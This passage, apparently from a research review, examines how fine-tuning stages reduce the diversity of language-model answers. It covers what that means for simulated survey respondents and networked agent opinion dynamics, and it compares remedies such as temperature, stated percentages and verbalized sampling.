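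Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage that removes the variety can differ even within one model family and on one measure. They tested Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released a version from every training stage, on 15 tasks, including summarizing, writing stories and discussing contested values. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

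To compare the studies, the table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Model and measure | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, SD of survey answers (Ziaei) | −52% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 Think, differences in meaning (Karouzos and colleagues) | −62% | −4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, differences in meaning (Karouzos and colleagues) | −38% | −23% |
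| Token entropy (Liu) | −10% | −24% |

The training data probably explain much of the contrast between the two Olmo versions. The example answers for Think came from two other models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match its examples, so a model trained on less varied examples gives less varied answers. Instruct started from the supervised Think model, yet it recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. DPO could then remove more variety from Instruct because more remained.

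Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow answers much either. When the Olmo developers applied it directly to the base model, with no supervised or preference stage, the resulting models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. But these models were trained for specific skills, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In a simulated survey, training can remove nonsensical answers, which helps, or minority opinions, which doesn't. A researcher who only counts different answers can't tell these losses apart.

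Two other studies explain why some measures show no loss. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), one answer from a tuned model can contain information that a base model provides only over many attempts. An essay can present several views at once, but a survey respondent has to pick one point on a scale. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), further preference training did not reduce the number of answers that differed in ways relevant to the task, and sometimes increased it. That experiment started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned and which may have had less variety left to lose.

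### Any of the methods can narrow a model

A controlled experiment supports the idea that the data matter as much as the method. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) took six disagreements about values, such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained a separate copy of each model to favor each side. Each training question described an everyday decision with one reasonable answer for each side.

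Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all made the favored side dominant, even on topics absent from the training data. Supervised fine-tuning did this within a small fraction of its first pass through the data. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty strengthened the effect.

The models also became worse at adopting the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. This could affect simulated respondents, whose personas often hold views that a model's training discourages. Only a small share of the failures were refusals. In most cases, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Extra training on that task alone restored much of the lost ability and changed the models' default answers little.

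This experiment deliberately used one-sided training data, so it shows what each method can do but not how much each contributes in commercial models.

### Base models do better where people disagree

If fine-tuning narrows answers, base models should have an advantage on questions that divide people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested this with 20 datasets covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other behavior. They asked 45 models to predict how a group's answers would be distributed. The score for each question was:

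score = 100 × (1 − distance from the human answers / average distance of an even split from the human answers)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares, and the average covers all questions in the dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that always predicts an even split averages 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9.

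Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and became a loss once the entropy of people's answers passed about 80% of its maximum, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Using a statistical analysis, they divided the average effect into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from less varied predictions.

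The scoring method may account for part of this pattern. Suppose predicting an even split is off by 0.25 on average across a set of yes-or-no questions. A model that always predicts 50–50 would score 100 on a question that divides people equally and −80 on one with a 95–5 split. Base models with vague predictions would therefore score best on questions where people disagree, even if their predictions contained no information about the disagreement.

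The researchers also read base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages, because that worked better for tuned models. But a model can state the right percentages and still fail to produce individual answers in those proportions. The comparison therefore probably understates how much variety a tuned model loses when it answers as one person at a time. It also can't separate the effects of supervised and preference fine-tuning, because it treats everything after the base model as one step.

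The Centaur models are versions of Llama fine-tuned on human behavior in psychology experiments. The 70B version scored 8.5, while an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 16.6. Both improved on the base model, but Centaur's improvement came from keeping its ability to predict divided opinions, while ordinary tuning helped mostly on questions where people agree.

### Why researchers don't simply use base models

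Base models often fail to give a usable answer. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave about 500 people per task short descriptions of an immigrant, a job applicant, a prospective tenant or an employee's salary. People rated how close a relationship they could imagine with the immigrant, whether they would hire the applicant or invite the tenant to a viewing, and how fair the salary was. Five base models and six tuned models rated the same descriptions 200 times each, without a persona.

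Depending on the model and task, 7% to 77% of the base models' answers were invalid, compared with 0% to 14% for tuned models and less than 1% for people. Many base models wrote text without choosing an option, or listed several. The valid answers varied much more than those of tuned models:

| SD of ratings for the same description | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social closeness (7 points) | 1.42 | 1.50–2.14 | 0.15–0.67 |
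| Hiring (5 points) | 0.95 | 0.92–1.42 | 0.12–0.51 |
| Renting (5 points) | 1.04 | 1.04–1.45 | 0.00–0.61 |
| Fair salary (11 points) | 2.10 | 1.96–2.55 | 0.52–1.99 |

The base models' ratings vary about as much as people's, or more, but much of that variation seems to be noise. Raising the monthly salary from €4,800 to €13,600 moved people's ratings 3 points towards "unfairly high". It moved the base models' ratings by at most 0.17 points, and for four of the five models the ratings hardly changed. The largest tuned models' ratings moved by 1.2 and 2.0 points.

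Tuned models had a different fault. Most were more willing to invite trans applicants to view a property, while people were less willing. Weeber and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to respond favorably to words such as "trans", but didn't test which training stage caused this.

### How much can preference fine-tuning explain?

There is strong evidence that post-training as a whole makes answers more uniform. The share of this effect due to preference fine-tuning ranges from none in Ziaei's survey test to about 70% in Liu's entropy figures, with about a third for Olmo 3 Instruct and very little for Olmo 3 Think. None of these studies measured the full answer probabilities of simulated survey respondents at every stage, so the size of the effect in surveys remains uncertain. Ku and colleagues found that removing refusal training had mixed effects, so it is not a simple alternative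 explanation.

Preference fine-tuning can clearly reduce the variety of a model's responses, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally causes most of the loss. Supervised fine-tuning on narrow examples can remove as much variety or more. A better preference objective would therefore only partly fix the problem, because a method that preserves the starting model's variety can't restore opinions the model has already stopped expressing.

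## What happens when simulated people influence one another?

Researchers sometimes let simulated respondents post, reply to one another and debate, for instance to study how polarization spreads or to test a social media platform's design without experimenting on its users. A simulated respondent that reads other participants' messages and writes its own is usually called an agent.

Lost variance can do more damage when simulated people interact than in a survey, because small differences between people can decide what a crowd does. In Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. If all 100 have the average threshold of 49.5, nobody joins. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a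 Boundary* argues more generally that some group outcomes appear only when agents differ enough from one another.

### Two classical models of opinion change

In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly average the opinions around them:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j's opinion. The sum includes person i's own opinion, and the weights each person gives add up to 1. If influence can travel between any two people and at least one person gives some weight to their own view, the group ends in complete agreement. The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones, with the most central people's opinions weighted most.

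Real groups often fail to agree. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen allowed for this in 1990 by keeping people partly attached to their first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = s × Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − s) × xᵢ(0)

The number s measures how open people are to influence. When s is below 1, some disagreement usually survives. In both models every new opinion is an average of earlier ones, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start.

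### Adding a prior that everyone shares

If one language model plays every agent, all the agents may lean towards that model's default view. In an invented example, two equal camps start with opinions of +1 and −1. Each round, an agent's new opinion is 0.5 times its old opinion, plus 0.3 times the group mean, plus 0.2 times a common prior of 0.4.

The group mean and the prior are the same for both camps, so the gap between the camps halves every round, falling from 2 to 0.06 after five rounds. The mean, m, becomes 0.8m + 0.08 each round, so it rises from 0 to 0.27 over the same five rounds and approaches 0.4 in later ones.

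| Rule for the new opinion | Gap after five rounds | Mean after five rounds | Mean if everyone starts at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot: 0.5 own, 0.5 group | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen: 0.5 own, 0.3 group, 0.2 first opinion | 0.84 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared prior: 0.5 own, 0.3 group, 0.2 prior | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The gap closes just as fast under DeGroot averaging, so agreement alone is not evidence of a shared prior. The last two columns are more useful because, with a shared prior, groups drift to the same position wherever they start, and like-minded groups become more moderate.

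Simulated people could also agree because the model tends to say yes, or because they all read the same posts. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the model's default view, reversing the statement under discussion, or hiding the posts.

### Partisans who drift towards the model's own view

Chuang and colleagues (2024) had agents talk in pairs and used a classifier to score their replies. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents tended to converge on accurate information. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) adds that the groups fragmented only when the prompt gave agents confirmation bias, the habit of favoring information that fits one's existing beliefs.

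Convergence on the truth might just reflect good reasoning, but *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) found the same drift on political questions. GPT-3.5 wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The researchers then ran 40 debates on each of four topics: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Each debate had one Republican, one Democrat and a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". Before the debate and after each round, every agent privately rated how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10.

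The third agent, which represents the model's default view, barely moved. The partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. The default was closer to the Democrat's view on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republican moved further. The drift also occurred when the researchers left the third agent out, so the partisans were not simply responding to it. Simulated partisans may therefore start a debate too far apart, as earlier comparisons with surveys found, and end it too close together.

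Two Republican agents that debated each other also became more moderate, as the shared-prior rule predicts, and so did pairs of Democratic agents. In an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues (2023), by contrast, people became more polarized after discussing government policy in like-minded groups of Labour or Conservative supporters in England. Some of this difference may arise because an agent that starts near the end of a 0–10 scale has little room to become more extreme.

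The best evidence that the prior causes the drift comes from an experiment that changed the prior. Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had written while playing a Republican. In the debate about racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 1.9 and 5.1, depending on how many of the model's weights the training could adjust. The partisan agents moved in the same direction, although their life stories had not changed. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. However, the training may also have changed how the model plays each persona, so the debate may not account for all of the shift.

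### How strong is the pull?

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the pull in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. Their formula has the same form as the one in the invented example, with an added term for each agent's first opinion. They had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines or gun control, and fitted the weights separately for three model families.

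| What the next opinion depends on | Weight per round |
|---|---|
| The agent's current opinion | 0.60–0.70 |
| The opinions of its neighbours in the network | 0.004–0.17 |
| The agent's first opinion | 0–0.04 |
| A prior shared by all agents | 0.17–0.37 |

Neighbours have less weight here than in the invented example, and the prior has about as much or more. In the long run, the current-opinion and neighbour terms only pass on the influence of first opinions and the prior. First opinions therefore contribute a share of λ₀/(λ₀ + λ_b), where λ₀ is their weight and λ_b is the prior's. This share is at most 12% for these models, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their initial stance.

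Adding the prior to a classical model cut the error in the predicted group mean by up to 88%, although for Gemma 3 on climate change it made the error slightly larger. The prior barely improved predictions of the variance. In several cases, a formula that assumes no influence between agents predicted the group as well as any other, so part of the drift would probably happen without a conversation.

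Besides opinion, the prior term may also include effects of the prompts and the scoring, as Probine and colleagues warn. They scored each post by its similarity to one text supporting the policy or claim and one opposing it. Until an agent had posted, they scored its written instructions instead. A difference in style between instructions and posts could therefore look like a change of opinion.

### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

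In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, a question with no factual answer about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. In each exchange, one agent tried to persuade another. The listener could accept the argument and move one step towards the speaker on a seven-point scale, reject it, or ignore it.

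Some groups of agents discussed the statement that the ship is the same, and others discussed the statement that it is different. Groups came to agree with whichever statement they were given, whether their opinions were evenly spread at the start or split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. A bias toward one answer about the ship should have led the agents to accept one statement and reject the other, so this result is evidence of a tendency to agree with the given statement.

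When starting opinions were evenly spread, Llama 3 8B agents usually moved towards the other agent's opinion, whatever it was, while Mistral 7B agents mostly gave way to agents who agreed with the statement. When 101 of the 140 agents began strongly opposed to the statement and the rest opposed it less strongly, Mistral groups still ended up agreeing with it, while Llama groups stayed opposed.

The rules of the simulation may explain how Mistral could produce that outcome even when no agent starts on the agreeing side. An agent that rejects an argument moves one step away from the speaker's position, so a mild opponent who rejects a strong opponent's argument moves towards agreement.

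A shared prior and agreeableness can also occur together. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) told each of eight small models the probability it had given that a claim was true, showed it another agent's estimate, and recorded its revised answer. If agents simply averaged, the mean of two agents who influenced each other equally would stay the same. The table shows how far the mean moved for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

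| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.19 | −0.09 |

The two small Qwen models moved towards belief by about the same amount whether a claim was true or false, as agreeable models would. Gemma 2 and Llama moved towards the correct answer, so their prior knowledge had an effect. Such small shifts add up over many exchanges. In real groups of 12 agents, the average belief in false claims ended at 0.14 for Llama and 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B.

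### Reading the same posts

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tested how seeing one another's posts affects LLM agents. Twelve agents wrote short posts about platform rules, such as labels for AI-generated content, over six rounds. In some trials they saw the topic and five posts from the previous round, ranked by other agents' likes. In the control trials they saw only the topic.

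Seeing the posts made the agents' final wording slightly more alike. The similarity score, which has a maximum of 1, rose by 0.008 for the four main models and 0.011 for three larger ones. The effect on opinions was less consistent. For the main models, agents on one preselected side of an issue were 3.9 percentage points less likely to stay on that side. For the larger models, the drop was 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

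Reading the same text therefore seems a weak cause of agreement, at least over six rounds. The number of accounts expressing a view didn't clearly matter either. When agents saw the same number of messages pushing one side, four accounts had no reliable advantage over one.

### Does it matter who talks to whom?

In a network, each agent sees only some of the others' messages. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, discuss subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia for 80 rounds. They prompted each agent to weight its own previous opinion at 60% or 80%. On a 0-to-1 opinion scale, the standard deviation of final opinions averaged 0.083 over 315 runs, compared with a starting value of about 0.4 in the Bitcoin runs.

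DeGroot's model was useless for predicting where these groups would end up. It named the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, when guessing would be right 33% of the time. Groups that started mostly in favor of Bitcoin could turn against it, and groups that started mostly against veganism could come round to it. But the model predicted the speed of agreement well:

rounds needed to halve the disagreement = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

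Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. It is close to 1 when agents have few contacts or mostly trust themselves. Disagreement halves in 6.6 rounds when λ₂ is 0.9 and in 3.1 rounds when it is 0.8.

A weak shared prior could explain both results. If it moved opinions 3% closer to it each round, less than 9% of the starting mean would remain after 80 rounds, but a halving time of 6.6 rounds would fall only to 5.1. A pull too small to notice in one exchange can therefore determine where opinions end up after a long conversation.

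Dhayalkar also found that the network had little effect on agents' final beliefs. In the 12-agent groups, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents, which used formulas fitted to the single exchanges, the network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final mean. Stating opinions more assertively or more cautiously often made a large difference.

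The title *Network Topology Does Not Matter* is broader than these results support, because they mainly concern averages. A network can still affect how much disagreement survives. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), two camps, each with 50 agents, discussed the ship. When the camps had plenty of contact, most Llama 3.2 3B agents left their extreme positions within 20 rounds and moved towards agreement. When agents met only their own side, the extreme positions faded more slowly and several opinions survived.

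In the same experiment, Gemma 3 4B's agents were an exception. They stayed split 50–50 for all 100 rounds, however much the camps mixed. Their opinions began to shift only when the prompt told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. With enough mixing, they then moved towards agreement too. A small change in what simulated people know can determine whether they reach a consensus.

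### Results that fit the classical models

Some simulations do resemble the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents with different initial attitudes discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. Noah was fictional, which was meant to avoid prior opinions. When the researchers fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the average openness to influence was between 0.82 and 0.98, depending on the language model. The fit was good for most models and very close for DeepSeek V3.

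This support is weaker than it sounds. The prompt told agents to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to telling them to average. The fitted model had 25 adjustable parameters for roughly 100 observations, and the researchers didn't test it on new conversations.

Pokharel and Dantu did run such a test. Three agents repeatedly diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, each seeing one other agent's answer. In many conversations the probability of the correct disease rose above any agent's starting value, which no averaging rule allows. The researchers therefore added a hidden anchor, an unstated belief that keeps pulling each agent back. They estimated it from some conversations and used it to predict changes in others. The table gives R² for these predictions, which is negative when they are worse than always predicting the average change.

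| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | With hidden anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

Anchors helped only for Llama. Averaging explained just 13% of the changes in gpt-oss-20b's conversations, although Pokharel and Dantu describe those conversations as essentially classical averaging. Agents have a good reason to become more confident when they see that another has reached the same diagnosis, so rising confidence also doesn't prove a hidden belief.

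Piao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest challenge to the idea that simulated people always converge. According to Composta and colleagues' summary, the agents in that study agreed on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, but polarized on political ones. A prior shared by all agents can't produce this pattern, but one that depends on the persona could. If the prior is +0.8 for Republicans and −0.8 for Democrats, the rule in the invented example leaves a permanent gap of 0.64, even if both groups start at 0. The exaggerated party differences found in surveys could then reappear as polarization, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

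### What are the simulations compared with?

A simulation can follow a classical formula perfectly and still be unrealistic. In the English experiment, like-minded people became more extreme. If any of them moved beyond the group's original range of opinion, DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen averaging can't account for it, because both keep opinions within that range.

Of the simulations described in detail here, only the one by Taubenfeld and colleagues is compared with changes of opinion in real people, and those people lived in another country and discussed other issues. Yazici, Probine, He, and Pokharel and their colleagues compare their simulations with mathematical models. Dhayalkar also checks the simulation against the truth of the claims, and Usman and Williamson use agents that see no posts as their comparison. Both studies of the Ship of Theseus compare one simulated set-up with another.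 Without a human group that discussed the same question, researchers cannot tell whether the simulated people agree too much.

The wider literature compares simulations with real data more often, but many studies ignore variance. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reviewed 21 social simulations and found that most included some comparison with reality, but fewer than half assessed variance. Most of those that did found less variety than among people.

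### Keeping disagreement alive

The simplest remedy is to stop telling agents to average. When Yazici and colleagues removed the numerical weights from their prompts, the standard deviation of final opinions doubled to 0.165. Prompting agents to show confirmation bias, as Chuang and colleagues did, can also keep groups apart. But the researcher chooses how biased the agents are, so the resulting division is partly built into the simulation.

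Adding stubborn agents has a similar drawback. In Dhayalkar's large simulations, fixing 10% of agents at a belief of 0.95 cut the share of Llama groups that reached consensus from 100% to 0%. Some of this drop probably comes from how consensus was defined, as a standard deviation below 0.12. Even if the other 90% all agreed on 0.5, the stubborn agents would raise the standard deviation to about 0.135.

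Mixing different language models replaces one shared prior with several. He et al. put five models in one conversation and found that the models agreed more slowly and differed greatly in influence. They tested only one assignment of starting attitudes, with DeepSeek strongly positive and Llama 3.3 strongly negative, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of its starting attitude. Mixing also has a limit in principle. If the two camps in the invented example had priors of 0.4 and −0.2, they would end 0.24 apart wherever they started, and that gap would reflect differences between language models, not between people.

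Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest fine-tuning agents to keep them to a viewpoint, since the effect of training lasts longer than that of an instruction in a prompt. Their strongest next-word training lowered Mistral's score on a general knowledge test from 59.0% to 48.6%. Lighter next-word training followed by DPO moved the model's default view further and lowered the score only to 57.0%. These results don't show that the trained agents would change their minds as people do.

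Composta and colleagues instead started from real data, giving 100 agents political loyalties and activity levels from Twitter users who had discussed Italy's 2022 election. They ran the simulation for 21 virtual days. Opinions mostly moved towards neutral, much as in a Friedkin–Johnsen simulation run alongside, but in sudden steps. Coalitions that started with the same opinion followed exactly the same path.

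The researchers checked replies and hostility against the Twitter data, but not changes of opinion. With one model and recommendation method, the share of replies that stayed within each coalition had a median correlation of 0.85 with the real shares. But each correlation used only four coalitions, so it had to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and about 91% of these correlations did not.

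Other systems have matched real data more closely. Composta and colleagues report that S³ (Gao and colleagues, 2023), whose agents remember relevant posts, reproduced how attitudes and emotions spread through real networks. OpinioNet (Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole ideological communities and includes outside events and people's reluctance to change. Pokharel and Dantu report that it predicted real social media trajectories better than Friedkin–Johnsen and two other classical models.

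## Can prompting and sampling methods restore the variety?

Most researchers who simulate respondents can't retrain the model they use, but they can change its settings, its prompt and the way they turn its output into survey answers. Any of these changes can make the answers more varied, but it is harder to make them vary the way real people's answers do.

### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

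Raising the temperature seems the obvious remedy because it makes less probable answers more common. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested how well GPT-4o follows proportions stated in the prompt, a task that requires no knowledge of public opinion. They called the model 200 times for each set of proportions at temperature 1. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A every time. With the percentages swapped, it answered B every time. When asked to pick each of five numbers equally often, it gave the same number in 94% of calls.

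The reason lies in the scores that a model gives to each possible token before the software draws one. The gap between two scores, measured in units called nats, determines the odds between the two answers at temperature T:

odds = e^(gap / T)

With a gap of 14 nats, the second answer appears about once in 1.2 million calls at temperature 1 and about once in 1,100 calls at temperature 2, the highest that OpenAI allows. Jang and colleagues measured gaps larger than 14 nats on two of their targets. The last three columns of the table follow from the formula.

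| Requested split | Gap between top two answers | Odds at temperature 1 | Odds at temperature 2 | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–30–20 | 3.75 nats | 43 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 7 |
| 70–30 | 14.75 nats | 2.5 million to 1 | 1,600 to 1 | 17 |
| 40–30–15–10–5 | over 16 nats | over 8 million to 1 | over 2,900 to 1 | over 55 |

No single temperature would suit all three targets, and temperatures this high would ruin the output. At temperature 17, a token 30 nats below the favorite would still be about a sixth as likely, and with tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, a model would often pick such unlikely ones. In the free-text experiment described earlier, GPT-4 produced invented words at a temperature of only 1.4. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that tuned models' stories and other free texts remained too similar even at high temperatures.

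The same problem appears in answers to survey questions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 20 Pew questions as five personas, 50 times each. For 57 of the 100 question-persona pairs, all 50 answers were identical. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. On 13 questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the error only from 0.479 to 0.463.

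Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can do better. They can keep only the permitted answers and rescale their probabilities as strongly as they like without producing nonsense. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that this cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469. Giving every answer equal probability would have produced an error of 0.363. Rescaling restores some spread, but it can't change how the answers rank by probability, so it can't correct a model that ranks the wrong answer first.

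Instructions to reason step by step didn't solve the problem either. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. Its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told to avoid 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

Newer models differ widely on this task. GPT-5.4's most common number made up only 11% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times.

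The study also gives evidence on which training stage removes variety. For OLMo 2 7B, the average error on five targets rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore increased the error by about the same amount. The base model had a different prompt in this test, but the increase after supervised fine-tuning was almost as large when both versions received the same prompt, so the chat format can't explain it.

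### Asking for percentages instead of an answer

A model that can't produce answers in the right proportions may still be able to output those proportions as percentages. Software can then draw individual answers at random from those percentages.

On the artificial targets, GPT-4o's average error was 0.03 when it stated percentages and 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time. This is weak evidence, because the model only had to repeat the correct percentages from the prompt. In the more informative survey test, which used 100 Pew questions, GPT-4o's stated percentages had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for answers from 100 personas. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

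Meister and colleagues made a similar comparison for groups, such as Democrats, women or people from a particular country. They used American and international opinion surveys and a new survey of interest in 235 books. Each model gave one answer, wrote 30 answers in a row or stated percentages.

| Error | One answer (token probabilities) | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
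| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not measured | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model. These averages somewhat overstate how accurate the method would be without human data, because half of the prompts included the group's real answers to five other questions. On the American opinion and book questions, GPT-4's error was 0.204, while people asked to guess the same percentages had an error of 0.250. Meister and colleagues find this unimpressive because people are known to be bad at guessing what others think, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

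The models' answers also remained stereotyped. Models playing Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 12% and 33% among real Democrats. Matching the spread of real answers would not fix this, because the average would still be wrong.

The stated percentages can also be too even. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three open-weight models with the World Values Survey. The average entropy was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' token probabilities. Overly even percentages can produce misleadingly good scores where people's answers are also spread almost evenly over the options, as they are in Mongolia. Mongolia was OLMo 3.1 32B's second-best match among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost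 no Mongolian text.

The answer with the highest stated percentage matched the model's most probable direct answer on only 56% to 68% of questions. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the two distributions so that the model's direct answer usually remains the most probable. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement with the direct answer from 72% to 96%, but it increased the error against human data from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture may help describe the model, but a researcher simulating a population has little reason to accept the extra error.

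Stated percentages can thus restore much of the total spread of answers to a question and, if the prompt names a group, much of the spread within that group. But drawing each answer separately from these percentages removes any link between one simulated person's opinions on different questions. A researcher could ask for percentages for each detailed persona, but in the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, asking for probabilities did not reliably stop models from relying too heavily on demographics.

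### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need an answer from each individual, for example because the agents later talk to each other. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the place of the persona in the prompt. This lowered GPT-4o's error on the 100 Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect on the error.

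Some of the added variety reflected real political differences. Across 25 questions, the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the simulated gap had the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%.

The method increases the spread within personas, but a persona whose answer depends on the order of the options doesn't hold a lasting opinion. The method may therefore improve a one-off poll more than a simulation that follows the same people over time.

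### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues apply stated probabilities to free text with a method called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several responses, typically five, with a probability for each, and can then select one at random. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model tends to give the most typical response to any request, so repeated requests for a coffee joke tend to produce the same one. A typical response to a request for a list of coffee jokes with probabilities contains several different jokes.

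In a published example, the prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". All three ordinary responses were about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. The responses from verbalized sampling were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

In a poetry test, the base model behind Tulu 3 70B scored 45% on a measure of differences in meaning, not only wording. After DPO, the model scored 11% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling, or about two thirds of the base model's score. These scores don't show whether the variety matches that of a human population.

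Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several responses, with or without their probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4. Ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93 and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Asking for probabilities made a larger difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better, and sometimes worse, than asking for all possible answers at once.

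The most relevant test for simulating people had the model play someone being persuaded to donate to charity, with a persona matched to a real participant. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one, especially for larger models. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on real conversations from the same study. The comparison pooled all the donors, so it suggests that the overall spread became more realistic but doesn't show whether similar people differed from each other as much as they do in real life.

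There is also reason to expect the wrong proportions from verbalized sampling, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to recover the distribution a model learned from its training text, which needn't match public opinion. They count a close match with such text as a success. On the 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between verbalized sampling and their own request for percentages, with errors of 0.23 and 0.22.

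### Giving personas a life story

Another approach is to make the simulated people more varied. Anthology, a method from 2024, has a base model write life stories in response to the request "Tell me about yourself". Researchers then ask each invented person about age, political party and other attributes, and use the answers to match the stories to participants in a real study.

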